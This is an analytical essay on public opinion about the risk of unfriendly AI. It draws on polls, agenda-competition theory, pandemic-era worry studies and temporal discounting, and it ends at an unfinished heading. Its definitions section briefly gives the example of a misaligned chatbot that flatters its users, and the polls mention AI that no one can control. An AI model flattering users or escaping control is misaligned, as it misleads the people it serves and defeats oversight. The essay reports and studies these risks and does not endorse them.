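# Why the public gives little priority to the danger of unfriendly AI, and how economic stress and pessimism shape attention to long-term risks

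## What needs explaining: widespread concern, low priority

Unfriendly AI is artificial intelligence that is more capable than people and has goals that conflict with human survival or welfare. Since the early 2000s some researchers and philosophers have argued that such a system could kill everyone, though for most of that time they were few. The public's response to the danger is now a subject of study in its own right, overlapping with opinion research, the psychology of risk and the history of other threats such as nuclear war and climate change. In autumn 2026 most Americans told pollsters that the danger concerned them, but very few mentioned AI when asked for the country's most important problem.

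### The terms, and the older complaint

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, introduced the word "friendly" in the early 2000s to describe an AI whose goals are good for people. An unfriendly AI has goals that would leave people dead or badly off, and enough ability to pursue them against resistance, though it need not hate anyone.

Researchers now more often speak of misaligned AI, meaning an AI that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. This term is much broader than the older "unfriendly AI", which covers only the dangerous cases. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users when its makers wanted honesty is misaligned but does not threaten human survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes a future in which people survive under machines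 they can never again overrule, though pollsters mostly ask about extinction or survival.

For years the standard complaint among people who worried about unfriendly AI was that nobody else did. Strangers who readily saw the point about pandemics or nuclear war took the worry about AI for science fiction. The complaint rested largely on conversations and on how little the press wrote about the matter, and it was still common in 2022. It came with explanations, which people traded piecemeal in forum posts and comments, and no single author seems to stand behind them. The main ones are these:

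- Nearer problems, such as prices, wars and health care, use up the attention that people have for public affairs.
- Hard times make this worse, because somebody who struggles to pay the rent has little thought to spare for later decades.
- Many people do not believe that anyone will build machines more capable than humans, or they put the date so far off that it hardly matters.
- Some people expect resource depletion, decline or collapse, and a collapsing civilisation would never get as far as building such machines.
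- Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, even a small one, whereas everyone has heard of Hiroshima and remembers COVID-19.

*Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder* (2022), an essay from the same circles, adds a few more explanations. One is that people in the past also wrongly believed theirs was the most important century, which gives the public a reason to doubt the claim now. The essay also cites a general reluctance to take seriously what scientists take seriously, and a crisis in science journalism that breeds distrust of researchers. The argument from earlier centuries differs from everything else on the list because, if it is sound, the public has judged correctly and there is no failing to explain.

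All these explanations assume that people do not worry. Whether that is true depends on what counts as worrying, and pollsters measure at least three different things.

### Belief, stated concern and priority

Belief is whether people think the danger is likely. Stated concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks about the danger. Priority is whether people rank the issue among the most important, especially when they have to name the issues themselves. A person can be high on one and low on another without contradiction. For example, someone may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in fifty, find that chance appalling, and still vote based on grocery prices.

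Most American adults now say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, 38% were very concerned about this and 35% somewhat concerned, while a quarter were not concerned. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing to these measures in a telephone poll.

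Some of this concern has little to do with unfriendly AI. When Quinnipiac University pollsters made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. People who fear a terrorist with an AI assistant can answer "very concerned" to the survival question, as can people who fear an AI that no one can control.

In an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov survey (Android Central, 2025), 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If opinion changed little over the next eleven months, at least a third of Americans must belong to both this group and the 73% who worried about survival. Those people presumably fear something other than an AI more capable than humans. Still, when they don't have to choose between dangers, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own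 to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

AI ranks well below several other issues as a voting priority. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, less than four weeks before the midterm elections. Of those surveyed, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Among registered voters alone, about eight in ten named the economy or the cost of living (Associated Press, *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington*, 2026).

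Thirty-five percent is low for a question that let respondents pick several issues. The five percentages add up to 337, so the average respondent picked more than three of these issues alone, and AI could reach 35% without displacing any other issue from anyone's list.

The American polling company Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). Respondents answer in their own words, without a list to choose from, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% of Americans gave an answer in the category for the advancement of computers and technology. By comparison, 31% named an economic problem, 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 10% named immigration. From March to September, the technology category never rose above 1%, and in four of the seven months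 it was below half a percent.

The category covers more than AI, so the share for AI alone may be smaller. It could also be larger, because a respondent who said that AI was taking people's jobs might have been counted under unemployment. Neither correction would make much difference.

In the same Gallup table, the environment, pollution and climate change together also drew 1% in September. Climate change has had decades of campaigns, international treaties and visible disasters, and few people regard it as science fiction. Yet it is missing from the list too, so reasons that apply only to AI, such as disbelief in the technology or the lack of any precedent, cannot fully explain why AI is missing.

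It is also uncertain how much of the priority people give AI reflects concern about unfriendly AI. As an election issue, "artificial intelligence" includes harms that people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs and higher electricity bills. EconoTimes also reports that 72% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community, and that 30% of registered voters rated data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. Such concerns might explain much of why 35% counted AI among their issues. Every figure for the priority of AI is therefore best read as an upper limit on the priority of unfriendly AI.

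### Voters who expect extinction and rank other things first

Most polls of belief and most polls of priority reach different people, so they cannot show how the two go together in one mind. The Argument, an American online magazine, put both questions to the same 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, that 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues, and that 25% did the former without the latter. The remaining shares follow by subtraction:

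| Share of all voters | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not think it likely, or are unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About nine in ten of the voters who expect extinction (25 out of 27) do not put AI in their top two. Of the voters who do, shown in the first column, only about a third think extinction likely; the rest have other reasons. Expecting extinction seems to make little difference to the ranking. About 7% of those who expect it put AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). These percentages are calculated from rounded figures, so the true gap could be several points or nothing at all. Either way, it is small compared with what one would predict if expecting extinction led voters to prioritize AI.

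This is some evidence against the view that people neglect AI because they do not believe in the danger. If that were the reason, believers should rank the issue much higher than others do. The view could still be right if many of those who call the danger likely do not firmly believe it. A voter may tell a pollster "likely" out of dislike for AI, or because of films, without believing it firmly enough to act on. "Likely" also does not specify when. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in three hundred years can consistently worry about rent first.

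Jain and his colleagues tend to think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Jain compares it to the end of the constitutional right to abortion in the United States, which polls had shown would be unpopular but which hurt Republicans badly only after it happened. If so, the low priority voters give AI could change fast. But the headline's "don't care" goes too far, because voters could choose only two issues, and one who put AI third, behind prices and health care, falls in the 25%.

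### How wording moves the results

The number of places and the choice of verb are among the features of a question that can move a result by tens of points. Max Roser of Our World in Data, a research site, collected American surveys on AI because he distrusted any single one. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, quotes Quinnipiac's survival question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The wording is weak, because "could" and "potentially" refer only to a possibility, and a threat to survival is still some way from extinction.

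In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about a starker possibility, that AI "will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%, compared with 73% in the later Quinnipiac poll. The difference in wording probably explains part of this 27-point gap, but nobody can tell how much from these two surveys. They were conducted three years apart, and YouGov (2025) found that concern had been rising when it repeated its question. Quinnipiac also calls random telephone numbers, while YouGov surveys people who have signed up for its panel. Only a survey that put both wordings to comparable groups at the same time could separate these effects.

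Another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, and found 41% concerned and 45% not. Anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will, so the broader question should find at least as many people concerned. Yet the share was five points lower than for the question about AI in 2023. The gap is small and the surveys were taken at different times, but it may exist because "AI" reminds people of a story that "a technology" does not.

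Questions about concern don't separate how likely people think an outcome is from how bad they think it would be. In an American survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. Many people therefore think the chance is tiny, and many others think it is substantial. People in both groups can honestly answer "very concerned", because even a 1% chance of everyone dying is a large risk. So 73% of people can be concerned even though only 27% think extinction is likely. If we set aside that The Argument polled registered voters a few months earlier, at least 46% of Americans are concerned about something they do not think likely, as most people are about a house fire.

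The answer options also affect the results. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in June 2026 whether the growing use of AI made them more excited or more concerned, 52% said more concerned, 9% said more excited, and, as Roser notes, 37% chose the middle option, "equally". The question about survival had no midpoint, so people without much of an opinion had to pick a side, and "somewhat concerned" was an easy choice. The 38% who chose "very concerned" is therefore the more reliable figure.

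Roser excludes all polls from panels that anyone can join because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, it found 3%. This is a reason to be especially careful with the more dramatic findings about AI, because careless or joking answers inflate agreement with extreme statements, such as those about extinction, more than with ordinary ones.

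For priority, what matters most is how many answers people may give and whether they have to think of the answer themselves. The Weidenbaum Center's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* explains the usual case for open questions, which is that respondents use their own words and nobody has suggested a topic to them. Among the 10,492 people who have answered the center's open question since 2023, the economy and inflation came first. Closed lists remind people of things they had forgotten. In July 2026 Puck (2026), an American news outlet, had voters pick their first and second most important issue from a list of sixteen, and AI did slightly better than in Gallup's open question:

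| Survey (2026) | What respondents could answer | AI | Highest economic item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Own words, usually one answer | 1% (all technology) | 13%, cost of living |
| Puck, July | First choice from a list | 2% | 29%, cost of living |
| Puck, July | First or second choice from a list | 4% | 45%, cost of living |
| AP-NORC in EconoTimes, October | Several issues at once | 35% | 85%, economy |

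The Argument's 6%, from a question about two top issues, is close to Puck's 4%. Offering a list appears to matter little here, changing the result by about one point when people give a single answer. The share rises much more when people can choose every issue that matters to them. Many Americans will include AI on a long list of important issues, but almost none will rank it near the top.

### What people think could end humanity

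Another type of question asks only about extinction, leaving out everyday politics. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down, without prompting, the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next hundred years. The researchers used a language model to sort the answers into categories, checked the sorting by hand, and weighted the sample to match the British population. They compared the results with a 2023 YouGov poll in Britain that let people choose up to three causes from a list. YouGov (2025) gave the same kind of list to 1,128 American citizens in August 2025.

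| Cause of extinction | Britain 2024, own words (Rethink Priorities) | Britain 2023, from a list | United States 2025, from a list (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% | 34% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 37% | 29% | 26% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| AI | 9% | 17% | 16% |

AI ranks below the four familiar dangers in every column. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, had earlier asked a similar open question and found AI in about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch answers, so low figures like Britain's 9% are not unique to Britain.

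People also name AI more often when they choose from a list than when they write their own answers, while they name climate change and pandemics less often. Rethink Priorities points out that the question format partly explains the drops, because people who wrote their own answers nearly always gave three, while those with a list seem to have ticked about two. AI's rise is more interesting because it happened even though people gave fewer answers. The researchers guess that people may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible when they see it listed, or that they may think of it and leave it out for fear of looking silly. Either guess would also explain the old complaint, because a worried researcher who waited for strangers to bring up AI would have heard almost nothing from people who might have agreed with a pollster that it was a danger.

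Rethink Priorities acknowledges that these rankings are limited because they contain no probabilities. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible can still name the three most likely causes. Three percent of the Americans in the YouGov survey chose a zombie apocalypse, which gives some idea of how much noise to expect.

A question that limits people to three answers also makes causes compete for places, whether or not concern about one reduces concern about another. In Britain, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to mention AI. Rethink Priorities suspected that this was because they seldom mentioned climate change, which left a place free. The American figures are consistent with that explanation. In the YouGov survey, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose climate change, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI. Republicans may therefore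 not have feared AI more, even though more of them chose it.

In the same survey, 15% of Americans with family incomes under $50,000 chose AI, compared with 21% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. This is only weak evidence that income matters, because the groups had 450 and 242 people and the difference could be due to chance. The poorer group also chose nuclear war less often (48% against 58%) and answered "don't know" more often (14% against 6%). If income has an effect here, it seems to be on how much people engage with remote dangers in general, or with the questionnaire.

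People also put concerns other than the economy ahead of AI. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey that asked about the most important national problem in 107 countries between March and October 2025. The economy came first worldwide, but Americans put politics first, as did people in only eight other countries. Economic hardship alone is therefore unlikely to explain AI's low priority in the United States, where most polling on AI takes place.

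Why stated concern about unfriendly AI was low for so long is a separate question from why its priority is still low now that concern is common. The two questions call for different evidence, and an explanation that works for one can fail for the other. Disbelief may well account for much of the old indifference, but it fits badly with voters who call extinction likely and then rank AI no higher than other voters do. Competition from other issues could keep AI out of the top two places on a voter's list indefinitely, but it gives no obvious reason why people asked directly about the end of humanity would tell a pollster that it does not worry them.

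## How public issues compete for limited attention

A newspaper's front page has room for about eight stories, and most people name only one or two problems when a pollster asks what is wrong with the country. If issues compete for this limited attention, AI can lose out to inflation or a war even among people who take its danger seriously. Sociologists and communication researchers have developed this idea to explain news and politics, and psychologists have applied it to individual worry. The evidence is much better for competition over attention than for competition over worry.

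### Competition in the news and in politics

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treated public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for in "public arenas", such as the news media and political institutions. Each arena has a carrying capacity, the number of problems it can deal with at once. Attention to a problem in one arena increases attention to it in others. For example, a newspaper investigation may lead to a hearing in Congress, which gives newspapers more to report. This growth ends when the arenas are full, rival problems displace the problem, or the story is no longer dramatic.

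A problem's severity therefore affects its place on the agenda but does not determine it. Hilgartner and Bosk expected a few problems to get a great deal of attention, a few more to get a moderate amount, and the great majority to get almost none.

*Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) describes how a technological risk lost the competition for public attention in the United States. In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen sent Taco Bell shells to a laboratory, which found traces of StarLink, a genetically modified corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed. Food companies recalled millions of boxes, and press attention to plant biotechnology reached a record, but public concern hardly changed. Nisbet and Huge partly blame the timing, because a close presidential race and then the disputed Florida vote count dominated the news.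 They also note that editors assigned the story mainly to business and science reporters and did not treat it as a political scandal.

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argues that the audience's capacity is the tightest limit on attention to public issues. The number of cable channels and newsletters can grow, but people still have only 24 hours in a day. Even when surveys let people name as many problems as they liked, the average respondent named no more than four or five. Zhu also discusses Hilgartner and Bosk's idea of "surplus compassion", the concern people have left for other matters after dealing with the problems that affect them directly. Someone who thinks of unfriendly AI as a later generation's problem would have to draw on this surplus to care about it.

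Zhu put the competition into an equation for how an issue's standing changes from one week to the next:

change in P = b × M × (sum of Q) − c × P × (sum of N)

P is the share of the public that names the issue as the most important problem, and M is the amount of news about it. Q is the share that names a competing issue, N is the amount of news about that competitor, and the sums run over all competitors. The values on the right-hand side come from the previous week. The part before the minus sign is recruitment, in which news about the issue leads people who had named something else to switch to it. The part after it is defection, in which news about other issues leads people who had named this one to switch away. The constants b and c measure how effective the news is at producing each kind of switch.

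If everyone names exactly one issue, the sum of Q is 1 − P. The issue then stops gaining or losing ground when recruitment equals defection, at

P = bM / (bM + cN)

where N now stands for all competing news. If b and c are equal, an issue's share of the public settles at its share of the news, so 20 stories in every 100 would eventually give it 20% of the public.

Suppose that AI made up 5% of the news while only 1% of people named it, month after month. Then b would have to be about a fifth of c, which means that a story about AI persuades far fewer people than a story about another issue. An issue at 1% also has almost no supporters to lose, so on this model heavy coverage of other issues is not enough to explain AI's position. Either AI gets very little coverage, or the coverage it gets does not persuade people that AI is the country's main problem.

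Much of the news about an issue may not present it as a problem. *Situation or Social Problem*, an analysis of 475 newspaper articles about homelessness, found that some did not present homelessness as a social problem. Similarly, news about a chatbot's new features or a chip maker's share price covers AI but gives readers no reason to name it as a problem in a Gallup poll.

Zhu tested the equation on the budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, which together made up about 40% of Americans' answers to the most-important-problem question between June 1990 and April 1991. He compared the polls with the number of stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on three networks' evening news. News about the deficit shifted public concern from the war to the deficit, mostly around the government shutdown of October 1990. News about the war shifted concern the other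 way after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and again as fighting drew near. But news about either issue increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters often speculating about how the deficit or the war would affect the economy.

Zhu concludes that issues usually compete for attention, because four of the six effects had the predicted direction. Only two of the four were statistically significant, both between the deficit and the war. The data came from just 16 polls over 48 weeks, so most of the weekly figures were estimated by drawing a straight line between one poll and the next. Zhu also admits that shares for the whole population cannot show that any individual switched from one issue to another.

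Thirty years later Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, used far more data from Gallup's most-important-problem polls, covering 1958 to 2020. They found that issues mainly competed with one another and that the balance had not changed over time. Issues involving material values, such as economic security, were more likely to compete, while issues involving postmaterial values, such as self-expression, were more likely to rise and fall together. Some of this competition must arise because respondents name so few issues. But Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, also found displacement where no such limit applies, in Twitter posts, blogs and online news during the four months after the 2014 Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea.

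### Why a rise in one of Gallup's shares lowers the others

In Gallup (2026), the percentages of respondents naming each problem added up to between 133% and 143% each month from November 2025 to May 2026, so respondents gave an average of about 1.4 answers each. As long as that average stays the same, a rise in the percentage naming one problem must be offset by an equal total fall in the percentages naming others.

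In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86% of Americans named an economic problem, so at most 14% could have named only non-economic ones. In May 2026, 37% named an economic problem and 69% a non-economic one, so roughly one person in ten named both. If the same proportion had named both in February 2009, only about a quarter of Americans could have named any non-economic problem. Health care, terrorism and all other non-economic issues would have had to share that quarter, however strongly people felt about them.

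Total public attention is not perfectly fixed, so one issue can gain attention for a while without taking it from a particular other issue. According to Gallup's *Economy Surpasses Iraq as Most Important Problem* (2008), mentions of economic problems rose from 38% to 49% between January and February 2008, while mentions of the Iraq war stayed at about a quarter. By November, the economy had reached 77% and Iraq had fallen to 13%. But Gallup's *Economy Runaway Winner as Most Important Problem* (2008) attributes Iraq's fall partly to improving conditions there, so displacement by the economy may explain only part of it.

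When concern about the economy falls, the issues politicians are debating do not necessarily gain the most public attention. Gallup's *Smaller Majority Calls Economy “Most Important Problem”* reports that the share of Americans naming an economic issue as the country's top problem fell from 76% to 69% in a month in May 2009. Mentions of Iraq rose three points, while mentions of health care rose only two, to 9%, although politicians in Washington were heatedly debating health care reform. In January 1994, after President Clinton had made health care a top goal in the State of the Union address, 31% had named it.

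AI also had such an opening between December 2025 and February 2026, when economic mentions fell from 35% to 25%. Mentions of the government rose from 26% to 29%, the courts from 3% to 6% and elections from 3% to 5%, while technology fell from 1% to less than half a percent. If economic worries were the main thing keeping AI off the list, its share should have risen by at least a point or two. Limited space means that most issues must have low shares, but it does not explain why AI is always one of them.

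Gallup's question measures only which problem people put first, so these figures also don't show that anybody stopped worrying about the others. A woman who feared nuclear war as much in February 2009 as she had a year earlier would probably have named unemployment instead if her husband had just lost his job. The answers don't show who is short of money either. In May 2026, 39% of people with household incomes under $50,000 named an economic problem, as did 40% of those with $100,000 or more.

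Each March, Gallup also asks people how much they worry about each of about sixteen issues. People can worry a great deal about any number of them, so the total is not fixed. The average share who worried "a great deal" fell from 46% in 2025 to 43% in 2026, and the record low was 38% in March 2020, according to Gallup (2026). Worries on this list can evidently rise or fall together. Testing whether a new fear pushes out an old one is a separate matter and requires a sudden new fear.

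### Worry and attention during the pandemic

The finite pool of worry hypothesis is that people have limited emotional resources, so worrying more about one threat leaves less worry for others. The psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer laid the basis for it in 1991 by arguing that people have limited but renewable resources for coping with bad events. The psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to the environment, and in 2006 used it to help explain why global warming did not frighten people more. Concern about climate change fell in the recession after 2008, which seemed to support the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, people will worry more about unfriendly AI only if they worry less about something else.

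COVID-19 made a better test than a recession because it came suddenly and frightened people almost everywhere. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 2,777 people in Britain and Northern Ireland in April 2019. In June 2020, about three months into lockdown, 1,858 of them answered the same questions again. Three of four measures of how serious they thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Agreement that climate change was real rose very slightly.

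Evensen and colleagues also asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the United Kingdom, 43% said COVID-19 and 42% said climate change, but for the world, 55% said climate change and 33% said COVID-19.

On Twitter the pandemic had a much larger effect. Evensen and colleagues collected about 124 million posts from the UK region. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of them in the year before March 2020, and in 0.064% over the following six months. The share fell by more than half, although people's views of how serious climate change was had barely changed.

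This test has weaknesses. A third of the original respondents dropped out, and ratings of seriousness don't quite measure worry, since a person can judge a threat serious and feel calm about it. The 14 months also included large climate protests and the Australian wildfires, which might have raised concern by about as much as COVID-19 lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because few respondents had taken part in the protests, and the views of people who had heard of the protests or the fires changed no differently from those of people who hadn't.

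Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tested whether more worry about one threat leaves less worry for others. They also tested a finite pool of attention, in which more attention to one threat leaves less for others, whatever happens to worry. In the United States, Italy and China, they compared people's own reports of what they attended to and worried about with activity on Twitter and in the news. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it grew, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They found the same result in a large American sample that they followed over time. Weber, the main proponent of the finite pool of worry, co-wrote this paper, which provides some of the best evidence against it.

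Surveys elsewhere in Europe point the same way. Thea Gregersen and colleagues, in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry' for climate change?* (2022), used a Norwegian panel of 7,998 people and reached much the same conclusion as the British researchers. Ádám Stefkovics and Olivér Hortay, in *Fear of COVID-19 reinforces climate change beliefs* (2022), found that, across 28 European countries, people who feared the virus more also tended to worry more about the climate. That correlation alone is weak evidence against a limited supply of worry, because anxious people may worry more about everything and each could still have a limited supply. Studies that follow the same people over time are better evidence because they can show whether a person's old worry shrinks as a new one grows.

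Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh reached the opposite conclusion in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry in 2019 to 2021 Twitter discussions* (2022). On days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted less about climate change, and those posts contained less fear and anger. A finite pool of attention could also explain the drop in posts. It is harder for it to explain the change in emotion, which is the best evidence for a finite pool of worry. But different people may have been posting on the days with more cases and deaths. If the most alarmed climate campaigners had switched to writing about the virus, the remaining climate posts would sound calmer even if nobody's feelings about the climate had changed.

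Most of these results make sense if attention is limited and worry mostly is not. An hour spent reading about infection rates can't be spent reading about glaciers. But people can stay worried about something while paying it little attention, as a man with a sick mother might during a busy workday. Survey questions that name climate change remind people of it, and they are still worried. Nobody prompts people on Twitter, so what they post depends on what already has their attention.

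The polls on AI show the same pattern. Many people express concern when Quinnipiac names the danger, but hardly any mention it when Gallup asks its open-ended question. A finite pool of attention could explain why the same people would answer both ways, without assuming a finite pool of worry.

Public worry about AI may be less stable than worry about climate change. Evensen and colleagues suggest that after decades of publicity, climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Opinions tend to become more stable as a subject becomes familiar, and the idea of AI as a threat to survival is much newer to most people. A pandemic or a war might therefore reduce worry about AI, even though such events did not reduce worry about the climate.

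### "Other priorities" as a reason to reject the extinction warning

Some people say that other issues should come before AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed it. Rethink Priorities first found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why, and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by reason. Some comments could be counted under more than one reason.

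| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |
| AI has no physical form | 1% |

Competition between issues was thus the most common objection, well ahead of disbelief in extinction. Only about ten comments dismissed the danger as science fiction, a reaction that researchers worried about AI used to complain of. The most common pair of objections was "other priorities" and "not yet", with 8% giving both. These people seem to have wanted to deal with problems that already hurt people before one that might.

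The wording of the statement probably inflated the 36%. It ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which invited readers to compare them, and many commenters did. Others brought up climate change, which the statement had left out. The omission may explain why respondents younger than the median age of 30 mentioned other priorities more often (43%) than older ones (28%), though the researchers found this age gap while exploring the data and want a larger study to confirm it. People who object to the ranking may still support measures against the danger.

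The 36% is also a share of a minority. It comes to about 123 people, or 11% of everyone surveyed, and even they may have thought of their reasons afterwards. Many more people agree that AI should be a global priority but leave it off their own lists, and the survey cannot show why.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some researchers and campaigners think the risk of extinction from AI already gets too much attention. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said in June 2023 that a "ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that putting hypothetical harms first shifts money and lawmakers' attention away from existing ones. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, warned that speculative predictions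 could crowd out more immediate challenges.

Few of those who made the charge explained how the distraction would work, but Blake Richards and three co-authors did in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so the whole public can end up focusing on the same thing. They worried that AI would draw attention away from other global dangers such as climate change, but their argument also applies to the present harms of AI.

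Attention to one public issue may be taken from another issue or from something unrelated. An hour spent reading about extinction from AI might replace an hour of reading about biased hiring software, or an hour of football. Interest in one danger of a technology can also lead people to others, as news about the Gulf War made Americans more concerned about the recession.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge that such narratives do distract people. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate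 harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than catastrophic risks, whatever they had read.

This is good evidence against the idea that the two fears compete for a fixed amount of worry, and it agrees with most of the COVID-19 research. It is weaker evidence about attention, because asking people about each harm in turn already directs their attention to it. Whittaker and Buolamwini were talking mainly about regulation, legislation and funding, and an experiment with headlines cannot show what happens in those areas.

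Events there in 2023 give the charge only a little support. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, although extinction had been in the news for months. In August the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its 2021 grant and for a shorter period. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November gives the charge more support. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. But the organisers had chosen this focus on the grounds that other international bodies were already working on present harms.

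Competition could also run the other way, with AI's present harms keeping unfriendly AI off the agenda. Someone who gives AI one place on a list of the country's problems may use it for lost jobs or a nearby data center. This matters most when a legislature has time for only one AI bill and must decide what to include.

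## How scarcity and crisis narrow a person's attention

Issues compete for each person's attention as well as for news coverage, and a shortage of money might intensify that competition. In psychology, scarcity means having less money, time or food than one feels one needs. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argued in an influential 2013 book that scarcity changes how people think, whatever their character. If so, a family behind on its rent would have little attention left for unfriendly AI, even if it believed the danger was plausible. Researchers have tested most parts of this argument. People who are short of something do seem to concentrate on it, but the evidence that they therefore neglect the future is weak. There is also very little evidence on whether money trouble affects worry about extinction.

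### From a shortage to a neglected future

The argument has four steps:

1. A shortage captures attention. Somebody with plenty of money buys groceries without thinking about the bill, while somebody with little has to add it up in the aisle.
2. The person concentrates on the urgent need, and may handle it better as a result.
3. Matters outside that need get less thought, an effect that psychologists call tunnelling. A borrower may see that a payday loan covers this week's rent and overlook the interest rate.
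4. The future counts for less in the person's decisions, so harms that lie decades away seem less worth preventing.

Step 4 does not follow from the other three. A person can overlook next month's bill without valuing next month any less, and a reminder would be enough to correct the mistake. In 2014 the economists Johannes Haushofer and Ernst Fehr proposed a different argument for the same conclusion. *Adapting temporal preference to scarcity* (Blain, Globig and Sharot, 2025) summarises their view that poverty causes fear, sadness and other negative emotions, which make people favour immediate rewards. This view rests partly on laboratory studies in which people became less willing to wait for money after researchers put them in a bad mood. But people who are short of cash also want money sooner simply because they need it.

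### How discounting shrinks a distant harm

Temporal discounting means giving a benefit or a harm less weight the later it comes. Economists often assume that people discount exponentially:

V = A / (1 + r)^t

A is the weight the harm would have if it happened today, t is the number of years until it happens, r is the annual discount rate, and V is the weight it has now. Every year of delay removes the same proportion. Psychologists often use a hyperbolic formula instead:

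V = A / (1 + kt)

Here k sets how steep the discounting is, and each further year of delay reduces a reward's value by a smaller proportion than the year before. Someone who discounts this way may show present bias, preferring $500 today to $550 in a year but $550 in two years to $500 in one.

Take a harm that would have a weight of 1,000 if it happened today, and suppose that it is 30 years away. If k equals the annual rate, the two formulas agree after one year but not after 30:

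| Annual rate (r or k) | Weight now, exponential | Weight now, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 412 | 526 |
| 9.4% | 68 | 262 |
| 20% | 4 | 143 |

Under the exponential formula, raising the discount rate from 3% to 9.4% cuts the harm's weight to about a sixth. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, estimated the middle of these rates for low-income Americans who had just been paid.

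The effect of discounting also depends on how far away the harm is. At a discount rate of 9.4% a year, a harm valued at 1,000 still counts as 638 if it is five years away. Steep discounting can therefore explain indifference to unfriendly AI only among people who think it is far off.

### Games played with few or many shots

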